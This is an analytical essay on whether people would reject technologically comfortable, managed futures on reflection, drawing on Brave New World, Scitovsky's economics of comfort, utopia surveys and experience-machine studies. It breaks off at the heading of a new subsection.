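# Whether people would reject technologically comfortable futures on reflection

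## The question and the kinds of preference it involves

A comfortable managed future is an imagined society in which technology and its managers keep nearly everyone content, with some loss of freedom, effort, truth or depth. Many people say they would refuse to live in one, but the same people often choose comfort when it is offered. It is not obvious whether what they say or what they choose is better evidence of what they want. The most famous example is the World State in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932). Near the end of the novel, two characters argue about whether such a society is desirable.

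One of them is Mustapha Mond, who governs Western Europe as one of the planet's ten Controllers. The other, called the Savage, grew up outside the World State on a reservation in New Mexico and got most of his education from Shakespeare. Mond has just explained that every citizen must take a monthly treatment that floods the body with adrenalin. It has the tonic effects of fear and rage without the inconveniences. The Savage says that he likes the inconveniences. "We prefer to do things comfortably," Mond answers. The Savage replies that he doesn't want comfort; he wants God, poetry, real danger, freedom, goodness and sin. Mond tells him that he is claiming the right to be unhappy, and he agrees. Mond then lists what that right includes: old age, impotence, syphilis, cancer, hunger, lice, typhoid, constant fear of tomorrow and unspeakable pain. After a long silence the Savage claims them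 all, and Mond shrugs.

In *Brave New World*, Mond presents the Savage with a choice between comfort without poetry and poetry with typhoid. The Savage never asks why he can't have poetry without typhoid.

### The World State and Mond's case for it

The World State in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* grows its citizens in bottles. Technicians sort the embryos into five castes, from the Alphas, who do the intellectual work, down to the Epsilons, who operate the lifts. They can produce up to ninety-six identical people from one lower-caste egg, and they starve Epsilon embryos of oxygen to stunt their brains. Conditioning continues after birth. In one scene, nurses let Delta babies crawl towards picture books and roses, then set off sirens and electrify the floor. After two hundred of these lessons, the children will hate books and flowers for life. Loudspeakers under the pillows of sleeping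 children play whispered slogans and caste prejudice tens of thousands of times. The official in charge says the aim of all this is "liking what you've got to do".

In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, nobody has a family, and "mother" is a dirty word. People have plenty of sex and consider a long attachment to one person bad form. Medicine has abolished the signs of old age. A drug called soma gives a few hours of euphoria with no hangover, and people take it whenever something unpleasant happens. The main art form is the "feely", a film with tactile effects. Mustapha Mond, one of the World Controllers, keeps the Bible locked in a safe. Shakespeare is illegal, and the Controllers permit research only on the most immediate practical problems.

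Mond's defence of this is much better than a description of the place would suggest, partly because he concedes so much. He agrees that *Othello* is better than the feelies. He was a talented physicist and sometimes misses real science. He thinks there quite probably is a God. But he argues that two thousand million people depend on machines, and half of them would starve if the machines stopped. Machines need steady people to tend them, and strong feeling makes people unsteady. He thinks strong feeling builds up between wanting something and getting it, so the state shortens the wait. It gives up high art because, in his view, tragedy needs social instability as cars need steel. When the Savage objects that all this degrades people, Mond asks what position they have been degraded from. He replies that a happy, hard-working consumer is perfect by his own society's standard and can be called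 degraded only by some other standard.

Mond also cites two experiments. The Controllers once cleared Cyprus and settled it with twenty-two thousand Alphas, who had to govern themselves and do all the work, including menial jobs. The Alphas schemed to get better jobs or keep the good ones they had, and within six years they were fighting a civil war. After nineteen thousand had died, the survivors unanimously asked the Controllers to take the island back. In Ireland, the state cut the working day to four hours, giving people three and a half more hours of leisure than normal. They became restless and took much more soma, and Mond concludes that shorter hours would be cruel.

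A novelist invented these results for a character who is defending his own job, so they are not evidence about real people. They would be weak evidence even within the story. Conditioning had fitted the Cyprus settlers only for Alpha work. The Irish had learned from infancy to dislike solitude, and the lower castes among them had also learned to dislike books, so their trouble filling free time is unsurprising.

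Mond's own history weakens his case more than the experiments support it, because nobody in it considers the World State's arrangement and chooses it while both unconditioned and unafraid. Before the World State existed, governments refused to consider growing babies in bottles, England banned sleep-teaching, and reformers repeatedly failed to get the caste system adopted. Mond says that after the Nine Years' War and its anthrax bombs, people would accept almost any control for a quiet life. Yet when the new rulers made consumption compulsory, even those people objected on an enormous scale and went back to nature and reading. The state machine-gunned eight hundred of them at Golders Green and gassed two thousand more at the British Museum. The Controllers gave up on force and turned to conditioning only after these killings. The contentment of later generations is therefore an adaptive preference,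 one that people form by adjusting to the upbringing or options they happened to have.

The Savage's refusal also has a problem, which Huxley pointed out in his foreword to the 1946 edition. The book's most serious defect, he wrote, is that the Savage has only two alternatives, an insane life in the World State and a life in the village that is "hardly less queer and abnormal". The Savage ends in self-torture and suicide. Huxley said that if he rewrote the book, he would add a community of exiles living on the reservation, with a decentralised economy, co-operative politics, and a science that served people rather than requiring them to adapt to it. The Savage would get to know this community at first hand before he saw London.

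That change would affect not only the plot but also what refusing the World State shows about a person's preferences. Refusing it when the alternative is lice and typhoid shows a much stronger objection than refusing it in favour of Huxley's co-operative. A person who refuses it while picturing their own present life as the alternative is expressing a different preference again. Any report that people "would reject" a comfortable future is therefore incomplete unless it names what they would get instead.

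### What comfort is

Mond and the Savage both use the word "comfort" loosely. The economist Tibor Scitovsky gave it a narrower meaning in *The Joyless Economy* (1976, revised edition 1992). He took from neurophysiology the idea of arousal, which is roughly how excited the brain is, from deep sleep to panic. Comfort depends on how close arousal is to its optimum level, while pleasure comes from changes in the level. Scitovsky compared the two to speed and acceleration.

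Di Giovinazzo (2010), in *Towards an alternative paradigm of consumer behaviour*, credits psychologists such as Donald Hebb and Daniel Berlyne with the finding that a moderate level of arousal is the most gratifying. When arousal is too high, people eat, or turn the music down. When it is too low, they take up a sport, a book or a conversation. This view replaced an older one in which the best level was zero, and an animal acted only to remove a disturbance such as hunger or cold, then lay still until the next one. Psychologists gave up the older view because animals and people look for stimulation even when nothing is bothering them, according to Reason's *The Joyless Economy* (1977), a magazine review of Scitovsky's book. Scitovsky complained that economists had kept the part of the newer theory about lowering arousal and dropped the part about raising it.

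A person who stays permanently at A* has complete comfort but no pleasure, because nothing changes. Relief from cold, for example, is delightful only to somebody who has been cold. On Scitovsky's account, the absence of any disturbance eventually turns into boredom, which is itself painful.

Comfort, then, is freedom from pain, effort, want and worry. It is distinct from stimulation, and also from achievement and meaning, which Scitovsky's scale does not measure. The Wilson Quarterly's *What Do Consumers Really Want?* describes a debate about his work in which the architecture professor Michael Benedikt objected that a simple division into comfort and stimulation doesn't lead very far, and proposed six categories of need, from survival to freedom. *Brave New World* gives Benedikt some support. The World State provides arousal through feelies, Obstacle Golf and monthly doses of adrenalin,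 but the Savage is no happier for any of them. He misses real danger and poetry that means something, and a scale of excitement cannot measure either.

### Four kinds of preference

When someone claims that people "prefer" comfort, or that they don't, "prefer" can mean at least four things. An ordinary choice shows the differences. Suppose a woman has a free evening and can either read a difficult book she has been meaning to read or watch an undemanding series.

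Her stated preference is what she says she would choose or rather have. When asked at lunch, she says she would choose the book. She may be sincere, or she may be describing the person she would like to be, and her answer alone doesn't show which.

Her revealed preference is the ranking that an observer infers from what she chooses among the available options. At nine o'clock she is watching the series, so by this measure she prefers it. The idea goes back to a 1938 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson, who wanted a theory of demand that did not rely on unmeasurable sensations of pleasure. Di Giovinazzo presents it as completing a step taken by Vilfredo Pareto, who held that once individuals have revealed their preferences they can disappear from the theory. The theory then requires only that choices be consistent, so someone who picks A over B should not later pick B while A is still available.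 Formally, if a shopper buys bundle x at prices p when she could have afforded a different bundle y (p·y ≤ p·x), she must never buy y at other prices p′ unless x is then too expensive for her (p′·x > p′·y).

Consistency is a modest requirement, and it may be enough for predicting what shoppers will buy. Inferring what a person wants from her choices, let alone what is good for her, takes three further assumptions. The first is that her tastes are stable. If she watches the series on Monday and reads the book on Tuesday, with both available each night, her choices are inconsistent unless what she wanted changed overnight, and in that case neither choice reveals a lasting ranking. The second is that she knows her options. If she thinks the book is dull because a friend told her so, her choice reflects that belief and is weak evidence of how she would rank the two evenings themselves. The third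 is that she doesn't make mistakes. If she meant to watch one episode and the next three started automatically, the hours she spent watching are a poor guide to her preferences.

The assumption that tastes are stable is especially doubtful for comfort goods. *Scitovsky Was Right…and There Is More*, by Becchetti and Lubicz, draws on Scitovsky's idea that comfort goods relieve stress and give passing pleasure but can create dependence, and so weaken the skills people need to enjoy more stimulating things. If that is right, a year of evenings spent watching a series makes a book harder to enjoy, and the choice between them at the end of the year is partly a result of the earlier choices. Scitovsky called it unscientific to treat preferences as revealed by consumer behaviour. He wanted economists to observe different people in similar situations, and the same person in different ones, and to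 build a theory from the regularities and apparent contradictions.

Her reflective preference is what she prefers after she has actually informed herself, compared the options and reconsidered. She might read the first hundred pages, note for a month how she feels the morning after each kind of evening, talk it over with someone who has finished the book, and then decide. She may still choose the series, having concluded that her job wears her out and that the series is what she needs on a Thursday evening. Amartya Sen finds a similar idea in Scitovsky, arguing in *Rationality, Joy and Freedom* that Scitovsky turns rationality from consistent choice into an ideal of critical self-reflection.

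Her idealised preference is what she would prefer if she were fully informed and rational. She would know how each evening, and each year of such evenings, would turn out, and she would make no error in thinking about it. Nobody is ever fully informed and rational, so nobody can observe this preference. Philosophers still appeal to it because, by definition, it is free of the defects of the other three. A month of note-taking is fallible evidence about it, since a different month or a more persuasive friend might have led her to a different conclusion.

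Much confusion comes from mistaking one of these kinds of preference for another. A critic of comfort might hear people say that they would refuse the World State and report that they would reject it on reflection, although they haven't reflected on it. A defender might treat the hours people spend watching video as evidence that they have made up their minds. This mistake is easier to make, and does more damage, when the choice concerns a whole society. The woman can try both evenings and go back, but nobody has ever been offered a comfortable managed future, so people's choices reveal preferences only about small pieces of one. And a person who grew up in such a future would reflect on it with tastes that it had given them.

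### Two questions

Behavioural research can help answer what people would choose on reflection, but whether their choice determines if the future is good is an ethical question that such research can't answer. A person could think that everyone would refuse the World State after careful thought and would be wrong to, or that everyone would accept it and it would still be a disaster.

Both of Huxley's debaters hold views of this sort, and neither treats other people's preferences as decisive. Mond knows that earlier generations rejected his society, and he attributes this to stupidity and short-sightedness. Shortly before their conversation, the Savage threw a hospital's supply of soma out of a window in front of a crowd of Deltas waiting for it and announced that he would make them free "whether you want to or not", and the Deltas rioted.

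Answering the first question starts with describing the future, since people can't be for or against it until they know what it is. Next come hypothetical choices, especially Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives a person any experiences they like while they float in a tank. People's answers to these need correcting for bias. The report then turns to what people do when comfort is really available, and why this differs from what they say. After that come attempts to lead people through reflection, and the testimony of those who have lived both with and without such comfort. The second question, how much authority any of these answers has, is best considered after them.

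## Describing the future: what surveys of imagined societies find

A researcher who asks people whether they would live in *Brave New World* gets one answer to at least seven questions. A person might refuse because of any of these features of the World State:

- the castes
- the conditioning
- soma
- the loss of family and of lasting attachments
- the loss of freedom to live differently
- the false beliefs that censorship leaves people with
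- the lack of anything difficult to do

Someone who rejects the society in *Brave New World* only because of its castes would presumably accept an equally comfortable society without them, but someone who objects to the lack of challenge would reject that one too. A survey that asks only about the society as a whole can't distinguish between these two objections.

### Separating the features

Mond argues that the World State's features have to come together. Researchers can test them separately in a survey even if he is right, since people can give an opinion on a society that nobody could build. The usual tool is a factorial vignette study, in which respondents read short descriptions of imagined cases, called vignettes. The researcher starts with a basic description, picks some features that can be present or absent, writes a version for every combination, and gives the versions to respondents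 at random. Random assignment means that the people who read about castes are, on average, like the people who don't, so any difference between their answers comes from the castes or from chance.

In a hypothetical survey, the basic vignette describes a society where everyone is healthy, safe and content. The researcher can add any of five features: castes, a mood drug that everyone takes, state nurseries in place of families, a ban on leaving, and a lack of anything difficult to do. Each feature is either present or absent, so there are 32 versions. The researcher recruits 1,600 people, and 50 of them read each version. Everyone then says whether they would rather live in the society described than carry on with their present life.

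The average effect of the drug is a subtraction:

effect of the drug = average acceptance in the 16 versions with the drug − average acceptance in the 16 versions without it

Every version with the drug has a twin that differs only in lacking it. Castes, nurseries and the rest are therefore equally common on both sides of the subtraction, and their own effects cancel out. Suppose the results look like this, with each figure an average over eight versions:

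| | No drug | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| People may leave | 52% | 46% |
| People may not leave | 30% | 12% |

Average acceptance is (46 + 12) / 2 = 29% with the drug and (52 + 30) / 2 = 41% without it, so the drug lowers acceptance by 12 percentage points. The ban on leaving lowers it by (52 + 46) / 2 − (30 + 12) / 2 = 28 points, more than twice as much.

The drug's effect depends on whether people may leave, which the average doesn't show. Among these imaginary respondents, it reduces a society's appeal by only 6 points where they may leave, but by 18 where they may not. Statisticians call this an interaction. A survey about *Brave New World* alone could not detect it, because it covers only one of the 32 versions.

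The design also uses all 1,600 respondents to estimate the effect of every feature, with 800 on each side of the comparison. The drug's 12-point effect therefore has a standard error (the typical error due to chance) of about 2.4 points. If the researcher had compared two versions with 50 readers each, the standard error would have been about 9.5 points, and a 12-point gap could easily have been due to chance.

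This design still has problems. A few combinations of features may make little sense, such as a society with nothing difficult in it whose members are free to go and live somewhere hard, yet the average gives them the same weight as plausible ones. The average also doesn't show whether the drug puts everyone off a little or a few people off completely, unless each person rates several versions. The choice of alternative matters as much here as it did for the Savage. Comparing the imagined society with the reader's present life invites status quo bias, the tendency to favour whatever one already has. A researcher could treat the alternative as a sixth feature, so that half the respondents compare the society with their own life and half with some other future, but this would require 64 versions.

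### Whole societies and single properties

The best-known survey of imagined societies is much rougher than this. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky says he looked for an academic field that studied which utopias appeal to which people. The nearest he found was Utopian Studies, which is rooted in literary criticism. He also did his own polling, which he thinks people at the field's annual conference found pretty goofy. He collected the most appealing descriptions he could find, wrote some more, and had several hundred people, recruited through the online service Positly, rate them on a five-point scale.

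No description averaged as high as 4. The highest-rated one described a world where people may do anything that doesn't interfere with someone else's life, including buying and selling whatever they like and choosing their children's education. Technology and wealth let everyone afford what they want, and everyone is happy and fulfilled and has strong friendships. Karnofsky hadn't expected this description to rate highest, since his respondents overwhelmingly identified with the political left. A "government-focused utopia" he wrote himself scored very poorly.

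The winning description included wealth, happiness and friends as well as freedom, so its win doesn't show that people want freedom above all. Karnofsky also tested a version without the happiness, wealth and fulfilment, and it came third, so freedom probably has considerable appeal by itself. But the other descriptions in the top five all emphasised abundance, and even the pared-down version described people as able to do whatever they wanted, which suggests they would have the means. A factorial design would have varied freedom and abundance independently.

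Respondents rated single properties of a society much higher than whole societies. Karnofsky reports in *Visualizing Utopia* that "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" all scored 4.5 or higher.

Karnofsky's explanation is that detailed utopias tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because they leave out conflict and challenge, which give people meaning and hold relationships together (he points out that a lot of humour is at somebody's expense). They sound homogeneous because a writer can picture only so many ways of life, and each suits only a small part of the population, so applying one to everybody starts to look totalitarian. They sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they couldn't easily list, so an invented world always seems to lack something.

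Karnofsky's main example is *Walden Two*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's 1948 novel about a planned community whose members work four hours a day and spend the rest on art, sport and study. He grants that nearly every sentence of a summary sounds like an improvement on life today, but when he pictures the place he sees fake smiles and people playing tennis half-heartedly while wondering what it is all for. When he reads that the community raises children collectively and forbids people to thank each other, it begins to remind him of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. He suspects that turning a utopia into a dystopia, as Huxley did, is easier than it looks, because a detailed description of almost any future will worry readers in these three ways, even without cruelties such as the electric shocks in Huxley's novel.

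If he is right, the refusal of a comfortable future is partly a reaction to how it is described. But his survey doesn't test this explanation, since he didn't make one society more or less dull while holding the rest fixed. Simple arithmetic could also explain the result. Suppose a description has ten features, nine in ten readers like each one, and the dislikes are independent. Only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of readers will like all ten. Whole societies would then do worse than single properties even if every society were exciting, varied and familiar. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because all three high-scoring properties remove an evil, and removing hunger doesn't commit anyone to a view about how people should spend their time.

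The popularity of those properties is weak evidence that people would accept a society that has them. The World State in *Brave New World*, for example, has no hunger and no war, so two of the three results would count in its favour.

The low scores for whole societies also need careful interpretation. An average below 4 out of 5 can be far from rejection. For example, if three quarters of a group answer 4 and the rest answer 3, the average is 3.75. The sample was also modest in size, left-leaning, and drawn from people who take online surveys, so it is a poor guide to what the public thinks. But respondents' politics probably don't explain why they ranked a free-market utopia first, since they leaned left.

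Karnofsky sees a trade-off for anyone who wants to describe a good future. A description that stresses choice avoids offending people, because readers fill the gaps with things they already like, but it is hard to picture and so isn't very compelling. A vivid description runs into dullness, sameness and strangeness. For surveys, this means that a vague utopia's score partly measures what readers have supplied for themselves. (Whether people think differently about abstract and concrete cases in general is a matter for the later discussion of words and choices.)

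In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky arranges futures along a line from today's world minus something plainly bad, such as cancer, to a world where everyone feels the greatest possible pleasure all the time. In one society between these, nobody needs to work for food or medical care, and people make and enjoy very ambitious art, games and science. This society deliberately keeps jealousy, failed ambitions and arguments about taste. Another version adds much greater emotional calm, and Karnofsky thinks it predictably sounds a little duller and stranger. His favourite is a waiting room with a door to each of these worlds, where people choose a door and how they will reconsider later. He finds this arrangement fairly satisfying, though none of the four worlds satisfies him by itself.

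He also argues that people are right to resist a very different world when they haven't reached it step by step. Many features of the present would horrify someone from 300 years ago, but a person who lived through all 300 years might feel all right about them. His example is that many people now treat sex about as casually as the characters in *Brave New World* do, but nobody forces them to, and those who want monogamy can have it. Karnofsky finds this reassuring, but it can equally be a reason for worry, because people who would refuse a comfortable managed future if it were described to them today might still arrive in one through steps that each seemed fine. A survey about the final society doesn't measure their willingness to take each step. If their tastes changed along the way, their eventual approval would be an adaptive preference.

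### A world of pure pleasure

Kelly Inglis studied the far end of Karnofsky's line in *The Universal pure pleasure machine* (2021). She was responding to research on Nozick's experience machine, some of which had found majorities in favour of a modified machine. That might suggest that many people are open to hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. Inglis thought this didn't follow, because Nozick's machine offers a rich life in which a user might go on pursuing truth, beauty or philosophy, so someone could accept it for reasons unrelated to pleasure.

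Inglis therefore imagined a machine that provides only pleasure. It produces a constant high, like that of heroin, with no virtual world, and every sentient being is attached to one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, by the philosopher Lorenzo Buscicchi, she asked participants at a Chinese university, "is this a good future that we should desire to achieve?" Only 5.3% said yes. Inglis concluded that, as Nozick had assumed, most people are not satisfied with hedonism.

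Buscicchi doubts that the result is so clear. Inglis made the machine in her story universal because she thought this would keep moral concerns out of the answers, presumably since nobody would be left outside needing help. Buscicchi suspects it has the opposite effect. People tend to treat moral judgements as applying to everybody (murder is wrong whoever does it) and judgements about their own good as applying to themselves (playing video games may be bad for me and fine for you). A question about what should happen to all sentient beings therefore sounds like a moral one, especially when it is worded in terms of what "we should desire". A participant could believe that life on the machine would be wonderful for everyone attached to it and still answer no, because humanity ought to do something else with its time.

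He also objects that some participants may have imagined the machine would be boring, since it offers nothing to see or do. This contradicts the thought experiment, because a person in constant bliss isn't bored. Philosophers use the term "imaginative resistance" for answering a thought experiment while rejecting one of its stated conditions. Other participants may have pictured something like a room full of addicts and reacted with disgust.

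Both objections are plausible, but neither is supported by a measurement. To test the first, a researcher could give half the participants Inglis's question and ask the other half whether the machine would be good for the person attached to it. To test the second, she could ask people afterwards whether they had imagined being bored, then look at the answers of those who hadn't. Only 5.3% were in favour, so the biases would have to be very large to explain the lack of a majority.

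The result has limited bearing on *Brave New World*. Inglis's description doesn't mention castes, whispered slogans or a ruling class, so those can't easily explain the refusals. It seems that a world can be free of Mond's cruelties, and as pleasant as possible, and still strike nearly everyone as a bad thing to aim for. But Inglis also removed work, sport, sex, conversation and holidays, all of which the World State has. Refusing to give all of these up for a permanent high doesn't show that a person would reject a society that keeps them. Her machine also supplies an intense pleasure that most comfortable people never feel, so it doesn't test whether people would reject comfort.

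*Preferences for the long-term future*, an abandoned research proposal from 2019, suggests that people seem to recoil from futures that maximise one thing they claim to value and strip away the others. It proposes showing respondents scenarios from books that work out a possible future in detail. This would help with Inglis's problem but bring back Karnofsky's, since more detail gives readers more to dislike. Researchers can at least measure how much the added detail matters by giving short and long descriptions of the same society to different people.

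### How much happiness people want

Comfortable managed futures rest on the assumption that people want as much contentment as they can get and that only practical obstacles stop them. Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018), in *How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?*, call the general form of this assumption the maximisation principle, the idea that people aspire to the highest possible level of anything good once practical constraints are gone. In two studies, they asked 2,392 and 6,239 participants what level of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health, self-esteem, longevity and intelligence they would choose if they could have any level they liked.

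As Hornsey and colleagues had predicted, people in what they call holistic cultures, which emphasise contradiction, change and context, aspired to less of all seven goods than people elsewhere. Collectivism, the habit of putting the group before the individual, is unlikely to explain the difference, according to Medical Xpress (2018). Hornsey told the site that people's notions of perfection "embrace both light and dark".

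The cultural differences in what people wanted for their own lives disappeared when the same participants described their ideal society. If people in some countries avoided the top end of any scale, the differences should have appeared in both sets of answers. People may instead apply different standards to their own lives and to the world, so that a person might want the happiest possible society but only moderate happiness for herself. If so, "Would you live there?" and "Would it be a good society?" are different survey questions, and researchers shouldn't use the answer to one as a substitute for the other.

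*Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* supports the finding about individuals. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. In the article's cross-cultural data, happiness is not a top-ranked value in many societies, the wish to maximise it isn't universal, and ideal levels of happiness differ widely between regions. Mond's claim that a contented population has everything it could want would therefore be more persuasive in some countries than in others.

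These findings don't show that people side with the Savage. Choosing less than perfect health isn't the same as asking for typhoid, and someone who would set her own happiness a little below the maximum may still be willing to live in a society that offers more than she has now. Respondents also didn't have to give up any freedom to get more pleasure, or the reverse, whereas life in the World State involves that kind of trade-off.

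A National Bureau of Economic Research paper, whose abstract appears in Slashdot's *What Do People Want?*, comes closer to measuring how much people value each good. The economists collected over a million stated choices about 126 aspects of well-being from 3,358 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They used these choices to estimate how much people value a one-point gain in each aspect, on a scale from 0 to 100, relative to a one-point gain in the others. The method could roughly estimate how people would trade off comfort, freedom and challenge. However, it measures the value of small changes to an existing life, and someone who would give up a little freedom for a little less worry might refuse to give up all of it.

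### Futures that people describe or expect

These surveys all ask people to react to a future, or a list of goods, that someone else came up with. Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2022), in *Profiles of an Ideal Society*, instead studied ordinary people's own utopian visions in Australia, China, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most participants' visions fell into four types, which the researchers named Modern Green, Primitivist, Futurist and Religious. All four types appeared in every country, but how common each was varied.

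A single managed society probably couldn't be the ideal of both the Primitivists and the Futurists. This supports Karnofsky's point about homogeneity and suggests that whether people would reject such a society may depend on which group they belong to. But someone whose perfect society is religious might still prefer a comfortable secular one to what she has now, and asking about her utopia won't reveal that.

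In research on futures with AI, people's expectations are also easy to confuse with their wishes. Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *World-making for a future with sentient AI*, analysed 2,401 responses from the 2021 and 2023 waves of a nationally representative American survey. The survey asked people to imagine a world in which sentient AI is widespread and predict, among other things, whether people would exploit AI labour and treat AI cruelly. Someone who predicts cruelty does not necessarily want it. Similarly, someone who expects technology to make life comfortable and supervised may dread this, look forward to it, or be undecided.

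*Preferences for the long-term future* proposed surveying large, representative samples from several countries, with experiments within the survey that would show different respondents different framings, facts and arguments, partly to find out how fragile people's preferences are. To use invented figures again, such a survey might find that 30% of people accept a comfortable society after reading only its description, and 50% do after reading one paragraph in its defence. Neither percentage would then be a safe estimate of what the same people would think after a month of considering both sides.

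## Asking about one life: the experience machine and correcting for bias

People who judge an imagined society may be thinking of themselves, of everyone who would live there, or of what is morally right. Robert Nozick's experience machine narrows the question to one person's life. Researchers have reworded it many times, so their results can show how much the usual answer depends on the wording.

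### Nozick's two versions

Nozick introduced the experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Neuropsychologists stimulate a user's brain so that she thinks and feels she is writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book, while she floats in a tank with electrodes on her head. She spends her life there without knowing it, except that every two years she comes out briefly to choose her experiences for the next two. Nozick told readers not to worry about who would service the machines, and said that other people could plug in too, so nobody had to stay out for their sake.

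Nozick expected readers to refuse to plug in, and he suggested three reasons. People want to do things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with something deeper than a human-made world. If people care about any of these for its own sake, pleasure isn't the only thing they care about.

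In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick dropped the breaks, so the user enters for the rest of her life. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy now supply the machines. The user forgets having entered, can pick experiences from a library that novelists and psychologists have enhanced, and can switch on a random device if she wants some uncertainty. Removing the breaks was an improvement, because even a hedonist could object to having to leave the machine. When a researcher later tested the 1974 version, 9% of the people who refused said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

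Both versions assume that the machine works and that nobody outside needs the user's help. Both ask about prudential value, meaning what is good for the person living the life, as distinct from what is morally good. Nozick also wanted readers to compare the machine with an ordinary life, not a life of torture. But he didn't say whether a user would still experience the company of her own friends and family, and this omission turned out to matter a great deal.

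### How many people refuse, and why

Most people who read Nozick's story refuse to enter the experience machine. Dan Weijers gave the 1974 version to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality (*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 2013). Hindriks and Douven (2018) used a shorter version, and 71% refused. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 77% said they would not enter the machine, about 13% said they would, and the rest gave no clear yes or no.

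Weijers also asked his students to explain their choice. Of those who refused, 34% gave a reason that contradicted the story, such as a fear that the machine would break down or be less blissful than promised. This is imaginative resistance, and it means these students turned down a worse machine than the one on offer. Weijers attributed another 10% to overactive imagination, which means adding unpleasant details to the story. His examples included students who found the machine scary or unnatural. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this is unfair, since the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

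Imaginative resistance alone can't explain the majority. It affected roughly 22 of the 66 refusals. Without those students, 44 prefer reality and 13 prefer the machine, so 77% still prefer reality. Even if all 22 had switched to the machine once they accepted the scenario's terms, reality would have won by 44 to 35. This assumes that the students knew why they had refused. Weijers warns that some may have felt uneasy first and looked for a reason afterwards. A student who wrote about breakdowns might have been reacting to the unreality, or the other way round.

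Other refusals came from a sense of duty. One of Weijers's students wrote of having responsibilities to others, although Nozick had told readers to set these aside. People may be unable to do this on request, just as jurors can't always ignore what a judge tells them to ignore. Fear may also put people off climbing into the tank, in the way it keeps some people from ever going to the dentist even though they know they would be better off if they went. Refusing out of fear would be an attempt to avoid distress, so it would hardly count against hedonism, but nobody seems to have measured how common it is.

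In 2018, Guido Löhr tested whether philosophers, who have more practice with thought experiments, follow the rules better than laypeople. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, imaginative failures affected 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople who did. Some of the philosophers explained that they couldn't ignore a husband and son, or that a girlfriend would be sad. The philosophers also gave inconsistent answers to different versions of the machine, and were only slightly more consistent than laypeople. There is therefore little reason to trust the PhilPapers figure more than the students' answers. Philosophers' answers may even be less independent, because many philosophers first read about the machine in a textbook that presented refusal as the right response.

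### Starting inside the machine

People with status quo bias rarely notice it, so experiments can reveal it more directly than their own explanations. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes studies in which researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar, chosen at random, for filling in a survey, and then let them swap. About half should have received the item they liked less, but only about 10% swapped. In another study, electricity customers chose between six combinations of price and reliability. One group was used to a reliable, expensive service and the other to a cheaper, less reliable one. Around 60% of each group preferred the combination labelled as their current one, and only 6% wanted what the other group had.

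The machine invites the same bias, because the reader's present life is one of the two options. In 1994 Adam Kolber proposed turning the question round and asking people whether they would leave a machine that they were already in. Felipe De Brigard tried this on undergraduates who had never studied philosophy, and published the results as *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010). He asked them to imagine a stranger turning up one Saturday morning to apologise for a mix-up: their whole life so far has been a computer program. They can stay connected or go back to reality. De Brigard wrote three vignettes, each for 24 students, and The Chronicle of Higher Education gives the percentages:

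| What students learned about their real life | Chose reality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

People often quote the 13% without mentioning the prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the large majority who won't plug in with the 13% who would unplug, and attributes the difference to status quo bias. But Weijers confirms in a note that the figure is three of the 24 students who responded to the prison vignette. Someone with no status quo bias might still prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell. The fairer comparison is with the students who were told nothing about their real life, 54% of whom chose reality.

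A fall from 84% to 54% is still large, but the two figures come from different groups of students, because De Brigard didn't test Nozick's own version. A percentage based on 24 people also has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, and the gap between "nothing" and "Monaco" is only one student.

The Monaco result is nevertheless the most surprising of the three. The life offered there was both real and luxurious, so someone who cared only about pleasure and reality should have left the machine, yet half the students stayed. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they already have, whether or not it is virtual. In a further vignette, he told students only that their real life was not at all like the one they knew, and 59% stayed. His 2025 chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, mentions risk aversion alongside status quo bias. Risk aversion needs to be distinguished from bias,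 because a person who turns down an unfamiliar life in case it is worse may be judging the odds sensibly.

### Lost relationships

Basil Smith objected in 2011 that De Brigard's students had an ordinary reason to stay. Anyone who leaves for Monaco loses her parents, friends, partner and home, and has to start again among strangers. Wanting to keep the people one loves isn't irrational, so it isn't a bias.

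*There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) describes the two versions Smith tested. In one, people who return to reality must build new relationships and get used to a new place. In the other, someone has recreated everything for them, so they lose nothing. Smith surveyed a much more varied group than De Brigard did, in two countries, and 71% stayed in the machine when leaving meant starting again. That was 12 percentage points more than in De Brigard's closest vignette, and Weijers thinks Smith's extra emphasis on starting again explains most of the difference. He accepts that the lost relationships exaggerated the bias in De Brigard's results, but he doesn't think they account for all of it.

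Weijers's own early thought experiment has the same weakness. In the "Trip to Reality", a philosopher at a conference takes a pill that wakes her from an experience machine. Reality is slightly duller than the life she knew, and nearly all her friends and family are either in machines or don't exist. She can take another pill and go back with no memory of the trip. Weijers found that far more people would go back than would enter Nozick's machine. But staying in reality would leave her lonelier as well as less comfortable, so a reader could send her back without any bias towards the status quo.

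Smith also argued that no survey could test the experience machine, because someone filling in a questionnaire can't share the state of mind of a person who really faces the choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a calm respondent is likely to judge better than a frightened one. That is a good reply if the aim is to learn what people think on calm reflection, but it doesn't help predict what they would do if they were really offered the machine.

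### Choosing for a stranger

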